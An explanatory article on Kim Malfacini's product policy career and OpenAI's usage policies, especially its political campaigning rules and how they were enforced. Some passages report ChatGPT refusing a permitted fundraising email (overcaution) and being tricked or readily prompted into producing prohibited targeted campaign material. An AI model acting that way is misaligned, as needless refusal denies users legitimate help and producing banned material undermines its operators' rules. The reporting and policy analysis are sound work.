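# Kim Malfacini: career and policy work at OpenAI

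## Education and career before OpenAI

Kim Malfacini works on product policy at OpenAI. OpenAI credited her as usage policy lead in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. She wrote about AI systems that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance in *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships* (2025).

People who do this kind of work have a good deal of discretion. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the rules of 30 AI developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. The developers alone decided what to prohibit, and they rarely disclosed how they enforced it. Laws go through a legislature and then the courts, but OpenAI's own staff write the rules for using ChatGPT, so it matters where they learned to write rules.

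### Rules for people and rules for models

A usage policy is an AI company's rules for what customers and developers may do with its models. Klyman calls this an "acceptable use policy". The rules are legally binding because companies include them in their terms of service or model licenses, and a company can limit or close the account of anyone who breaks them.

Model behavior is how a model responds, including what it refuses, as shaped by training and written guidelines. OpenAI publishes its guidelines in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the Spec, which covers the model, from the usage policies, which cover what people do with it.

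A deployer is a person or company that builds a product on someone else's AI model and offers it to users. OpenAI usually calls deployers "developers".

Suppose a deployer, such as a campaign consultant, uses an OpenAI model to build a chatbot that talks to voters on a candidate's behalf. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page from 2026, prohibits public-facing campaign chatbots, although it allows candidates to get help drafting a speech that a person will deliver. Each of the chatbot's answers might be harmless on its own, such as where the candidate stands on bus fares or when the polls open, so a model that receives only one question has little reason to refuse it. The chatbot itself breaks the rule, and OpenAI has to look at the whole application to detect this.

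Suppose someone asks the same model for a letter threatening a neighbor, and the model declines. That refusal is model behavior, and it doesn't require anyone at the company to review the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also prohibit threats, so a user who tricks the model into writing the letter has still broken a rule.

Product policy means writing, enforcing and explaining the rules for using a company's products. In the campaign case, someone has to decide where help with a speech ends and automated campaigning begins, write the rule in words a consultant can follow, and tell reviewers what to look for. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* lists all of these tasks as the Product Policy team's work, both for ChatGPT and for the interface through which deployers reach the models. The campaign and threat rules above are in their 2026 wording,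 and no source names Malfacini as having written either.

Usage policies and the rules for model behavior influence each other. Klyman quotes OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-4, in which the company says it reduced some material in the training data, such as certain erotic content, because it violated the usage policies, and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. But the two sets of rules do not always match, since many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users from generating rude content. OpenAI's Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults such as tone, which a deployer or user can change. So a person drafting a usage policy cannot assume that the model will enforce it or respond the same way in every product.

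### From UCLA to Sunrun

Nearly everything known about Malfacini's earlier working life comes from *Kim Malfacini*, a page on The Org, a website of company organization charts and short staff profiles. The page has no date or named author and reads like a CV condensed by someone else. It gives years for her studies but not for her jobs. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, also identifies her as working on product policy at OpenAI. The Org is the only source for her earlier jobs, so they are better treated as probable than as established.

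Malfacini studied at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2005 to 2009 and earned a bachelor's degree in global studies. She represented undergraduates on the Campus Sustainability Committee and researched recycling and biomedical waste handling as a research assistant for UCLA's Education for Sustainable Living program. Her profile on The Org also lists her as a campus organizer for the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition, an environmental group, and as an advocacy and outreach intern for the nonprofit Artists for a New South Africa. Both sound like student positions, though the profile gives no dates for them.

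She was an environmental action volunteer in the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer program. She made and installed hand-washing stations and directed the construction of 25 latrines for more than 300 people. The Org does not list the country or the years.

Malfacini then worked at Sunrun, which installs home solar panels, as a public policy analyst, senior manager and director. If she held those titles in that order, she rose from research to running part of the work. According to The Org, she developed and carried out legislative and regulatory campaigns, oversaw the company's legislative and regulatory affairs in the Southeast, and reduced its risk across western and southeastern markets.

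A rooftop solar company needs policy staff because state governments decide much of its business, including what households earn for the power they send back to the grid. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy interview *As Residential Solar’s Capabilities Expand, Does New Growth Await?*, Sunrun's chief policy officer, Hoskins, said the company then operated in 22 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, and that its policy team dealt with policymakers in all of them and in the federal government. Hoskins, who had earlier sat on the Maryland Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, also oversaw communications at Sunrun and called that work critical to policy. Hoskins was describing the whole department, and The Org does not name any bills or rate cases Malfacini worked on, so those remain unknown.

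### Governance and product policy at Meta

Malfacini next worked at Meta, where The Org lists her as governance manager and product policy manager. The dates are again missing. The company's name doesn't help date the job, because Facebook became Meta in October 2021 but a profile written afterwards would probably use the new name for earlier years too. If The Org has the order right, her time at Sunrun and Meta came before her GPT-4 credit of March 2023.

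According to The Org, her work at Meta was "overseeing hundreds of NGOs" and improving product policies with the expertise of academics, researchers, think tanks, civil society organizations, activists and users. "Overseeing" probably means managing Meta's relations with the NGOs, since Meta does not supervise independent organizations.

Much of what Meta has published about how it consults such groups concerns its Content Policy Stakeholder Engagement team, which finds outside experts and affected groups, collects their views and passes them to the staff who write the rules. Slides from Meta list product policies among the areas the team covers, along with the Community Standards (the rules for what people may post), business policies and misinformation. The overlap with Malfacini's profile suggests she may have worked on that team but doesn't establish it. The Org doesn't name her team,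 and a large company can have several groups that talk to NGOs.

*How Can Platform Engagement with Academics and Civil Society Representatives...* (2022), by Meta employees Stern, Shirazyan and Fanlo, gives the most detailed account of the method and sets out three principles for choosing whom to ask.

They put expertise first because the company cannot employ a specialist on every new problem, and its own specialists may share blind spots. They count lived experience as expertise, so the team can consult a group targeted by a certain kind of speech as readily as a professor. Inclusivity is meant to correct for local norms, since a rule on adult nudity that seems lax in the Middle East can seem prudish in Scandinavia. Inclusivity is difficult to achieve in authoritarian countries, where there may be few independent groups to consult, and the team sometimes relies on academics who study the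 country from abroad. The team also provides prepaid data cards, translation and sign language for people who could not otherwise take part.

The account is weakest on transparency, the remaining principle. The team explains the process to the people it consults and tries to report back after a decision, though sometimes slowly. It does not publish their names without consent. Stern and colleagues argue that doing so would endanger some of them and make others less frank. That is a reasonable defense, but it means outsiders cannot check whether Meta listened to a fair range of people. The legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin, whom Stern and colleagues quote, points out that the company controls who gets access and does not promise to balance the interests it hears. She still considers Facebook's process the closest existing model for bringing civil society into this kind of rulemaking.

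Facebook's response to COVID-19 is an example of this procedure. When the pandemic began, the company already had a general approach to misinformation. It removed false claims that could directly contribute to imminent physical harm, reduced the spread of other material that fact-checkers had judged false, and informed users about it. Policy staff then had to decide which false health claims, if any, met the test for removal. The experts behind the general approach had offered no easy answer. Some stressed how hard it is to separate misinformation from opinion. Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, held that whether a restriction is justified depends on how direct, severe and immediate the harm is. Researchers on political instability warned that the same falsehood can be harmless in one country and incite violence in another. Jacob Mchangama, a free speech advocate,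 thought it dangerous for private companies to decide what is true unless there is clear harm.

Facebook kept adding to its list of specific claims to remove. In March 2020 it said it would remove posts claiming that physical distancing does not help. It added the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips in December, and the claim that vaccines cause autism in February 2021. Writing the list meant turning an abstract test about imminent harm into entries that reviewers could apply to posts, which is the kind of work a product policy job requires.

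The outsiders' influence on the result is difficult to judge. Stern and colleagues were describing their own employer, and they write that consultation is one input among several, including company priorities. Meta's *Input from external stakeholders* (2023) describes a rule against harmful stereotypes that consultation helped to frame, but the company again chose the example. By November 2024, Meta (2024) was promising an outreach plan whenever it revised the Community Standards, with a summary of the consultation published beside the new text. Malfacini was at OpenAI by then, so the later practice provides little evidence about her earlier job.

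### Cambridge, and what carried over

In 2022 Malfacini began a master's degree in AI ethics and society at the University of Cambridge. The Org still lists the degree as in progress. That entry is probably out of date, since a master's begun in 2022 would normally have ended well before 2026, but this doesn't show that she finished the degree.

When OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, Malfacini had been enrolled in the degree for at most fifteen months, or about half that if the course began in the autumn. Most of her preparation for leading usage policy for that model must therefore have come from earlier jobs. The claims below about those jobs are inferences from their descriptions, not from her own statements.

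Her job at Meta is the obvious link to her work at OpenAI, since her title there already included product policy. An AI company faces many of the same questions, such as how direct a harm must be before the company forbids something, whom to ask, and how to word the answer so that a reviewer in another country reads it the same way. Facebook's remedies are harder to apply. Facebook could show a doubtful post to fewer people or label it, but an AI company usually has to decide about a request before any post exists, often without knowing what the person will do with the text. It must also consider deployers, whose products may reach people the company never deals with directly.

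Malfacini's time at Sunrun may be relevant to her policy work at OpenAI. Sunrun had to comply with whatever a state commission decided, and people who work under such rules learn to look for undefined words and missing exceptions. Deployers read a usage policy in much the same way because their products depend on it, so someone who has read rules like this professionally has a fair idea of where a draft will fail.

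OpenAI's advertisement for a cyber policy manager gives this some support, though it is only one recent post. It calls for experience in turning technical risk into lasting rules, standards or decisions, but doesn't require a previous policy title. Someone could plausibly have gained that experience at a solar company or a social network. The student and Peace Corps work is less relevant. It suggests a long interest in public problems and some organizing ability, since it included building latrines for 300 people, but it would be a stretch to call it preparation for writing a chatbot's rules.

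## Work on usage policies at OpenAI

No source gives the date Malfacini joined OpenAI. The earliest firm date for her at the company is March 2023, when OpenAI published the GPT-4 report. She must have joined somewhat earlier, since OpenAI credited her for work done before the release. OpenAI changed its rules for developers three times between October 2022 and February 2023, but no source shows that she worked there during any of those changes.

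### The GPT-4 credits

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names Malfacini in three places. Most prominently, it lists her as "Usage policy lead" among the 19 core contributors to deployment, the work of getting a finished model to customers. "Lead" describes a role in the project more than a rank, since 18 of the 19 have "lead" or "co-lead" in their titles, but nobody else's title mentions usage policy.

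She is also one of 42 people credited with GPT-4's system card and broader impacts analysis. A system card is published with a model and describes its risks, testing and safeguards. GPT-4's covered bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, among other risks. Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger led the work, and OpenAI did not say what Malfacini or the other contributors each did.

Malfacini shares the remaining credit, "Trust & safety policy", with only Rosie Campbell, Andrea Vallone and Dave Willner, who was the trust and safety lead. This credit is the best evidence of whom she worked with. A very small group, whose members had different specialties, seems to have handled policy for the launch.

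### Rules for users and rules for the model

Vallone's title was "Detection & refusals policy lead". Refusals are part of model behavior, and OpenAI explained how it trained them in GPT-4. An early version of the model gave a general overview when asked how to make a bomb but declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI wanted the opposite in both cases. It had GPT-4 grade answers against a human-written rubric, sorting each into categories such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI then used the grades as rewards in further training. The finished model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often.

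Writing such a rubric is a different job from writing a usage policy. OpenAI has advertised for people who have experience "defining, refining and enforcing policies for ML models" and understand how to enforce them through training on human feedback. Its advertisements for the Product Policy team instead describe rules for using its services.

OpenAI acknowledged that, despite GPT-4's training, users could still trick the model into producing material that broke the company's usage guidelines, so it had to watch for abuse after release. Derek Chen led monitoring and response for the launch. Malfacini is credited for policy work and is not listed among the people who worked on monitoring and response.

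Malfacini may also have helped shape how the model behaved. OpenAI did not list her under "Model safety" or "Refusals", which suggests that she mainly worked on other things, but these lists do not reliably show who gave advice. Vallone led policy on refusals and is missing from the "Refusals" list. Malfacini probably discussed rules for the model with Vallone, since they shared a four-person policy credit, though no source describes her doing so.

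Malfacini is not named in OpenAI's later *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. She is also absent from the safety, policy and system card lists in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and from OpenAI's credits for its reasoning model o1. Vallone appears in all three. Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, list the contributors to two open-weight models alphabetically, and Malfacini is not among them. These absences are weak evidence that her work had changed, because none of the documents has a heading for usage policy, and the GPT-4o and o1 credits include thanks to unnamed employees.

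Malfacini could also have taken part in work on the Model Spec, but no known source says she did. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to it and that any employee can comment or propose changes. Joanne Jang, a product co-lead for GPT-4, later wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that she led model behavior and policy at OpenAI.

### From advance approval to later enforcement

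OpenAI's changelog for its usage policies begins in February 2021, when the company was still deciding which kinds of product developers could build. In the first entry, the company clarified that it did not allow tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021, and by November the document listed both the uses OpenAI would almost always approve and those it prohibited.

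Under this system, a deployer had to submit a pre-launch review form, and OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. The company reorganized the process as "App Review" in March 2022 and sorted applications into categories with requirements for each in June, but deployers still had to describe their products to OpenAI for a decision.

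From October 25, 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with the policies. In its changelog, OpenAI called this an "outcomes-based approach" without defining the term. It probably means that OpenAI would judge a product by its effects more than by its type.

An undated registration form from OpenAI fits this stage. Deployers had to submit a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes. They could launch as soon as they sent the form, provided the product complied with the rules and passed along an identifier for each end user. OpenAI could use these identifiers to trace abuse to one person using an app, when it might otherwise have to act against the whole app.

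Two weeks later, on November 9, OpenAI dropped registration too. It said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. From then on, a deployer could release an ordinary product to the public without first describing it to OpenAI.

The change is defensible because a two-minute recording shows little about how people will use a product after launch, and monitoring can detect uses that the deployer never mentioned or expected. Harmless products also reach customers sooner. But OpenAI may discover a harmful product only after people have used it, while advance review gave it at least one chance to reject it before launch.

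The next revision merged the use-case policies, which covered what a deployer could build, with the content policies, which covered what material people could generate. According to the changelog, the merger took place on February 15, 2023, and the new text gave more specific guidance on industries that OpenAI considered high risk. Engadget and other outlets dated the 2023 update to March. The changelog has no March entry, so the reporters may have been referring to a later edit or to the date the rules took effect.

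The merger came just before GPT-4's release, for which Malfacini was usage policy lead. She may well have worked on the merger, but no source names her as an author of this or any other revision.

OpenAI rewrote the policies again on January 10, 2024, to make them clearer and to add guidance for particular services. In January 2025 it clarified what the law already prohibited, and on October 29, 2025, it adopted one set of rules for all its products and services. The law firm Baker Donelson compared the October rules on professional advice with changes Anthropic had announced that August. Both companies stressed human oversight in regulated fields such as law, health care and insurance. The firm also pointed to new laws in California and other states that require licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care, so a company building a medical product in those states has to follow both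 its AI provider's terms and state law.

OpenAI made a similar change for some risks of its models as a whole in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tracks dangers from models under development. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now handle the risk of manipulation through its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring use after release. This gives the people who write and enforce usage policies more to do, because they now have to address a danger that the framework previously covered.

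### The November 2026 version

The current policies took effect on November 20, 2026, and again require advance approval in two cases. Customers need it to use the services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the national security requirements as existing ones that the company has now incorporated into the policies. Businesses that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, which the company calls "model-access intermediaries", also need approval. Deployers don't need approval just because their applications run on an OpenAI model, so most developers can still release applications without it, as they have since 2022.

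OpenAI can also grant exceptions for prohibited uses. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only that partner and use. This is similar to 2021, when OpenAI judged every new app case by case, but it now does so only for a few sensitive customers.

One change of wording affects many more deployers. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The new text refers to "high-stakes actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. Under the old wording, a deployer whose agent fills in and files benefit claims could have argued that the agency made the decision and the agent only did the paperwork. That argument is much harder to make now, because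 filing a claim is a submission.

### What deployers answer for

OpenAI treats creating an app for ChatGPT as agreement to terms that include its usage policies. Some of the rules are specifically for deployers. For example, anyone who offers a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a license must involve a licensed professional appropriately and must not suggest that the AI itself holds credentials.

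OpenAI gives deployers some ways to police their own users. On June 23, 2026, it released a safety dashboard that shows deployers which of their requests it blocked, grouped by end-user identifier, according to its developer *Changelog* (2026). The idea resembles the end-user identifiers on the old registration form. A deployer that sees that one customer sent most of its blocked requests can close that account before OpenAI acts against the whole product.

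The obvious objection is that rules enforced after the fact work only as well as the company enforces them. Once a company stops approving products in advance, it has to find violations and act on them itself, and it should publish enough about the results for outsiders to judge whether the system works. Klyman found that AI developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, which suggests that the industry has been slow to publish this information.

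OpenAI says it monitors use and enforces the policies, with privacy safeguards and "clear review processes". It gives developers moderation tools, lets anyone report misuse, and allows appeals from anyone who thinks it has made a mistake. The GPT-4o system card also mentions transparency reports. OpenAI has also recruited for enforcement work, advertising a *Product Policy Manager* post on "penalty systems".

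This is a fair answer to the criticism that nobody enforces the rules. But the usage policies give no figures for violations found, products shut down or appeals upheld, so a reader cannot tell from them whether monitoring catches most abuse or very little. The appeals process protects customers whom OpenAI has wrongly penalized, but not people harmed by a product whose violations OpenAI missed.

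### Malfacini's present role

Malfacini's present job is best described simply as product policy at OpenAI. The Org heads its profile of her "Product Policy" and calls her a "Product Policy coordinator" in the text. That sounds more junior than "usage policy lead", but the site's summary is too imprecise to show a change of rank. She may not lead the team. An August 2025 episode of Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Fuller, 2025) introduced Brian Fuller as "product policy leader at OpenAI", but it is unclear how many leaders the team has or whether she reports to him.

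The evidence that Malfacini still works at OpenAI is fairly old. Engadget's article naming her dates from August 2023, and The Org's profile is undated. The most recent dated source is her 2025 paper on companion AI, but its entry in the bibliographic database dblp lists no employer.

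## The 2023 election rules and their enforcement

Malfacini's fullest known public statement is an interview quoted in the Washington Post's August 2023 article *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads*. She explained how OpenAI had changed its rules on political campaigning and why it found them hard to enforce.

### From a general ban to "scaled uses"

OpenAI at first banned all campaign work. One of its lists from autumn 2022 put political campaigns alongside adult content, spam and hateful content, according to Goldmacher's 2023 New York Times article, *A Campaign Aide Didn't Write That Email. A.I. Did*. OpenAI's merged policy of February 2023 stated the ban in a single line, "Political campaigning or lobbying", with no definition or exceptions.

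Malfacini told the Post that the company had seen politics as an area of heightened risk and didn't want to "wade into those waters". She called the old policy "exceedingly broad". Read literally, it applied equally to a volunteer who fixed the grammar in a candidate's speech and a firm that mass-produced campaign letters. OpenAI reviewed the new political risks that ChatGPT created and decided to prohibit only "scaled uses" for campaigns or lobbying, meaning mass production or targeting of political material rather than help with a single text.

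According to the Post, a candidate could use ChatGPT to revise a draft of a stump speech, but not to write 100,000 different messages and email each one to a different voter. A speech can reach as many people, but they all hear the same words, and opponents can answer them. With 100,000 private emails, a campaign could promise lower taxes to one voter and higher spending to the next, and few people would notice. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, made a similar point to the Post about advertisements, saying that if only a thousand people see one, nobody else can check it.

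The other two examples were chatbots. A chatbot representing a candidate broke the rules, but a political group could build one that encouraged people to vote. The difference is probably that the candidate's chatbot tries to win over each voter in a private conversation, which is close to what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress he feared, while a turnout chatbot doesn't have to take a side. Scale doesn't explain the difference, because either chatbot could talk to huge numbers of voters. The examples don't cover a party that offers a turnout chatbot only in neighborhoods that favor its candidate.

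Malfacini had already described the narrower rule in March 2023, when she told Goldmacher that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here." Goldmacher wrote that Malfacini had helped create OpenAI's rules but did not say which ones. After the Times contacted OpenAI, the company added a ban on "generating high volumes of campaign materials" to its policy, which probably explains the March date in press reports. It is less clear whether the newspaper's questions caused the change, because Malfacini's account of a risk review suggests that OpenAI was already working on it. The questions may only have led it to finish the wording sooner.

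The Post described the March rules as a narrowing of the existing ban, and the February text supports this because it already prohibited all campaigning. Engadget presented the rules as a new ban. It reported that they covered high volumes of material, material aimed at particular demographics, campaign chatbots, and political advocacy or lobbying, with an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

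The new wording was hard for deployers to apply. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted Malfacini and asked what "scaled use" meant. The user wrote that most political fundraising emails come from firms that work for dozens of campaigns. A firm that drafts one email for each of 40 clients gives no client much help but produces a lot of campaign material. The user also pointed out that another OpenAI policy, on sharing and publication, still prohibited publishing any campaign content.

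### The newspaper's test

The Post asked ChatGPT to "Write a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump" and to make a case that would persuade a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT answered both requests almost instantly. The first response described Trump's policies as prioritizing economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for the women's families. The second listed ten Biden policies, including his climate commitments and his plan for student loan relief.

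In a June 2023 statement, Malfacini told the Post that these messages violated OpenAI's rules. She added that the company was building more safety capabilities and exploring tools to detect when people used ChatGPT for campaign materials. More than two months later, the chatbot was still writing tailored political messages.

Each prompt produced only one message, so Malfacini's answer shows that targeting a demographic group was enough to break the rule. This made the rule harder to enforce. OpenAI had told the news site Semafor in May that it was developing a classifier, a program that sorts text, to flag requests for large volumes of campaign or lobbying material. The classifier might flag requests for 100,000 emails but miss a request for a single message to suburban women.

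ChatGPT also initially refused a request that the new policy seemed to allow, since one fundraising email was not obviously a scaled use. When the Times asked for a Trump fundraising email in March, Goldmacher reported, the chatbot first said it could not promote a political agenda, then supplied a template. It would not make the email "angrier" but agreed to give it "more edge". By summer, it was readily writing prohibited campaign material.

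### Malfacini's explanation

Malfacini said the "nuanced" rules were difficult to enforce. OpenAI did not want its technical measures to accidentally block harmless material. She gave the examples of campaign materials for disease prevention and marketing for small businesses.

It is difficult to block campaign messages without also blocking harmless ones. A health department that wants a flu-shot reminder for women over 60 is asking for a short, persuasive message to a particular group, just as a political campaign would. Even a fairly accurate filter could do more harm than good if banned requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 breaks the campaign rule, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 campaign messages and about 1,000 harmless ones.

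But Malfacini's explanation fits the Post's prompts poorly. They contained a candidate's name, a target audience and an appeal for votes, a combination that a flu campaign wouldn't use. OpenAI could have blocked requests like these first and dealt with ambiguous ones later. Campaigns could have evaded such a filter by adding the candidate's name afterwards, but it would have stopped the examples the newspaper had already shown the company. OpenAI could also have flagged doubtful requests for review without blocking them. A mistaken flag would then have taken some of a reviewer's time, but the health department would still have had its reminder. Malfacini's reason justifies caution about automatic blocking, but it doesn't explain why the clearest violations still worked in August.

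OpenAI accepted more overblocking for images. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before the 2024 US election. The system refused to depict real people, a blunt rule that presumably also blocked many harmless jokes.

Targeted text remained easy to produce. On January 15, 2024, Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with Mozilla (2024), used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to generate personalized campaign ads for several kinds of voter in about five minutes. McCrosky needed no special tricks and inferred that OpenAI had neither trained nor instructed the model to refuse such requests. The test was too short to rule out that OpenAI reviewed accounts afterwards.

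### FiscalNote and the Dean Phillips chatbot

OpenAI acted faster in two cases involving deployers. The accounts of these cases don't mention Malfacini.

FiscalNote, a Washington company that supplies data to lobbyists, said in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the lobbying and advocacy industry. In May 2023, Semafor reported that OpenAI had told FiscalNote it could not advertise ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote deleted that statement from the release and added a note that ChatGPT could be used only for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". The company said it had never intended to break the rules.

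The dispute came from how FiscalNote had described two connected products. VoterVoice helps well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. SmartCheck used ChatGPT to advise grassroots groups on their emails, including subject lines and the number of links. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck. The distinction follows the scaled-use rule fairly closely. Semafor also cited a Cornell experiment that helps explain the concern about lobbying. Researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators, who were only slightly less likely to answer the emails written by AI.

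The second case was more severe. On January 15, 2024, the day of the Mozilla test, OpenAI published its plans for that year's elections. It would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools were at personalized persuasion, and it prohibited chatbots that pretended to be real people, such as candidates. Within days it barred the start-up Delphi from its platform. Delphi had made Dean.Bot, which imitated Representative Dean Phillips, for a super PAC (an outside group that raises money for political causes) supporting his presidential bid. Yen (2024), in *OpenAI Shuts Down ChatGPT Use in Bot Supporting Dean Phillips*, called the ban the company's first move against the use of its technology in political campaigns.

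Dean.Bot clearly broke the rules, and it also matched the candidate chatbot that the Post had listed as forbidden five months earlier. It would have broken them even if everything it told voters was true, though a news item titled *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* treats the case as a matter of misinformation. According to the same item, the super PAC planned to try again with an open-source alternative. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had warned in the Post that no single company's policies could govern AI in elections once there were many models to choose from.

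Both products were also public, and FiscalNote had advertised its plans. A campaign that privately drafts emails in ChatGPT is much harder to find. McLaughlin (2024), in *Politicians, lobbyists are banned from using ChatGPT for official campaign business*, suggested that OpenAI could presumably reject sign-ups from campaign email addresses, but that proving someone had used a chatbot would be difficult, particularly in local politics.

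### The campaigning rule in 2026

The wording became broader again after 2023. By January 2024, as Mozilla quoted it, the policy prohibited "Engaging in political campaigning or lobbying", with targeted materials as one example. The current usage policies also prohibit political campaigning without qualification, and OpenAI had adopted that wording by October 2025.

Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, noticed that this blanket ban did not match the company's own election statement. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits only "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The usage policies now link the words "political campaigning" to the help page on campaigning restrictions, which defines them the same way. So the ban is narrower than it looks, and it is still based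 mainly on the idea Malfacini explained in 2023.

The turnout chatbot is the only 2023 example that might be treated differently today. OpenAI bans public-facing chatbots for campaigning, so a nonpartisan group could probably still build a turnout chatbot, but a party might not be able to.

The current definition is stricter in other ways. It prohibits segmented messages even if a person checks them before they are sent, and campaigns may not use the tools to decide which voter gets which message. Its prohibited examples also include campaign emails and social media posts, so the size of the intended audience seems to matter as well as the number of texts. A campaign that asks for one post for its thousands of followers may therefore break the rule. The same request would probably have been allowed in March 2023, when the rule referred to "high volumes".

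OpenAI's stated reason for the limits has changed too. In 2024 it said it did not yet know how persuasive its tools were. It now says the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

### What campaigns paid for

The Washington Post returned to the subject in September 2026 with a review of campaign finance disclosures. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the review at length. The newspaper found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle. About 30 political action committees and parties had also paid the company. The Republican National Committee spent the most, about $9,700.

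A campaign can pay for ChatGPT without breaching the rules if it uses it for work such as internal memos, budgets and polling summaries. A survey of political consultants cited by the Post found that they mainly used AI for internal tasks. Two of the candidates gave stronger evidence of a breach by stating in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising. A third reported using AI to personalize messages or create synthetic media but did not name the software. Consultants told the newspaper that the filings understate how many candidates use AI to write to voters, which is plausible, since voters tend to distrust messages they know came from AI.

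The Post also tested ChatGPT again. In late July and early August, the newspaper asked for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. About a month later, ChatGPT refused the same prompt, saying it could not target a demographic group. It was less consistent with fundraising emails, writing one for a named candidate and refusing an identical request later the same day. This is better than in 2023, when the newspaper's targeted prompts worked, but a campaign that gets a refusal may only have to ask again.

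Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, complained to the Post that the rules can seem arbitrary. Wilson said a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education, but not to write a social media post promoting it. OpenAI kept the restriction through the midterms. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that the company was running an election "war room" in the last week of October to watch for uses that broke its terms.

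## The 2025 paper on AI companions and human relationships

Malfacini is the sole author of *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships*, published in *AI & Society* (volume 40, issue 7, pages 5527 to 5540). She examines how companion AI, which people use for friendship, emotional support or romance, affects their relationships with other people. This is separate from whether they enjoy the AI or feel better after talking to it.

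In this conceptual paper, Malfacini uses other people's evidence to consider how AI companions might affect human relationships and what designers could do about it. Practice with an AI may build social skills or erode them. A companion that relieves loneliness may encourage someone to see other people or become a substitute for seeing them. How someone treats an AI may also affect, for better or worse, how they treat people.

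Both directions are plausible in each case, so evidence is needed to determine which is more common. The answer may also differ between users. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), Malfacini emphasized that companions affect individuals differently and called for research on how the effects vary with geography, culture, sex and age.

Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which compares heavy ChatGPT and Replika users, treats "companion" and "assistant" as positions on a fluid continuum. The subject is therefore relevant to OpenAI, even though ChatGPT is a general-purpose product.

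### Social upskilling and deskilling

Social upskilling means getting better at dealing with other people by spending time with an AI, and social deskilling means getting worse at it. The argument for upskilling is that practice with an AI is private and easy to repeat. A shy person can rehearse an awkward conversation, get it wrong and try again without embarrassment. Knox and colleagues cite examples such as role-play for people training to offer mental health support and voice assistants with which autistic adolescents practiced conversation.

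Deskilling could happen because AI companions are too easy to deal with. They are nearly always available and usually agree with the user. Someone who spends most evenings with one gets little practice at waiting for a reply, compromising, or listening to a friend talk about a bad day.

The closest evidence comes from Chen and Hiniker's *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026). They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of about 18 and 25. The interviews averaged 66 minutes, and 13 participants also shared material from their chat histories. Six of the 16 had formed the relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

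Participants described learning social skills they could use with people. One said she had learned to tell a boyfriend when she was upset instead of keeping it in until she exploded. Another called her Replika companion "a trial run" and said its pep talks had helped her make friends when she started college. A minority said they felt less comfortable with people than before. Chen and Hiniker don't give a count for either group.

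One woman reported both upskilling and deskilling. Her companion regularly asked how she felt, and she said this had taught her to recognize her emotions and made her more patient when other people lashed out. She also said that after so much validation she found it hard to comfort someone who was going through a difficult time. These are different skills, and a user whose chatbot keeps asking about her feelings gets practice describing them but very little practice asking about someone else's. Upskilling and deskilling may therefore occur together, and a study that measured "social skill" as a single score could miss both.

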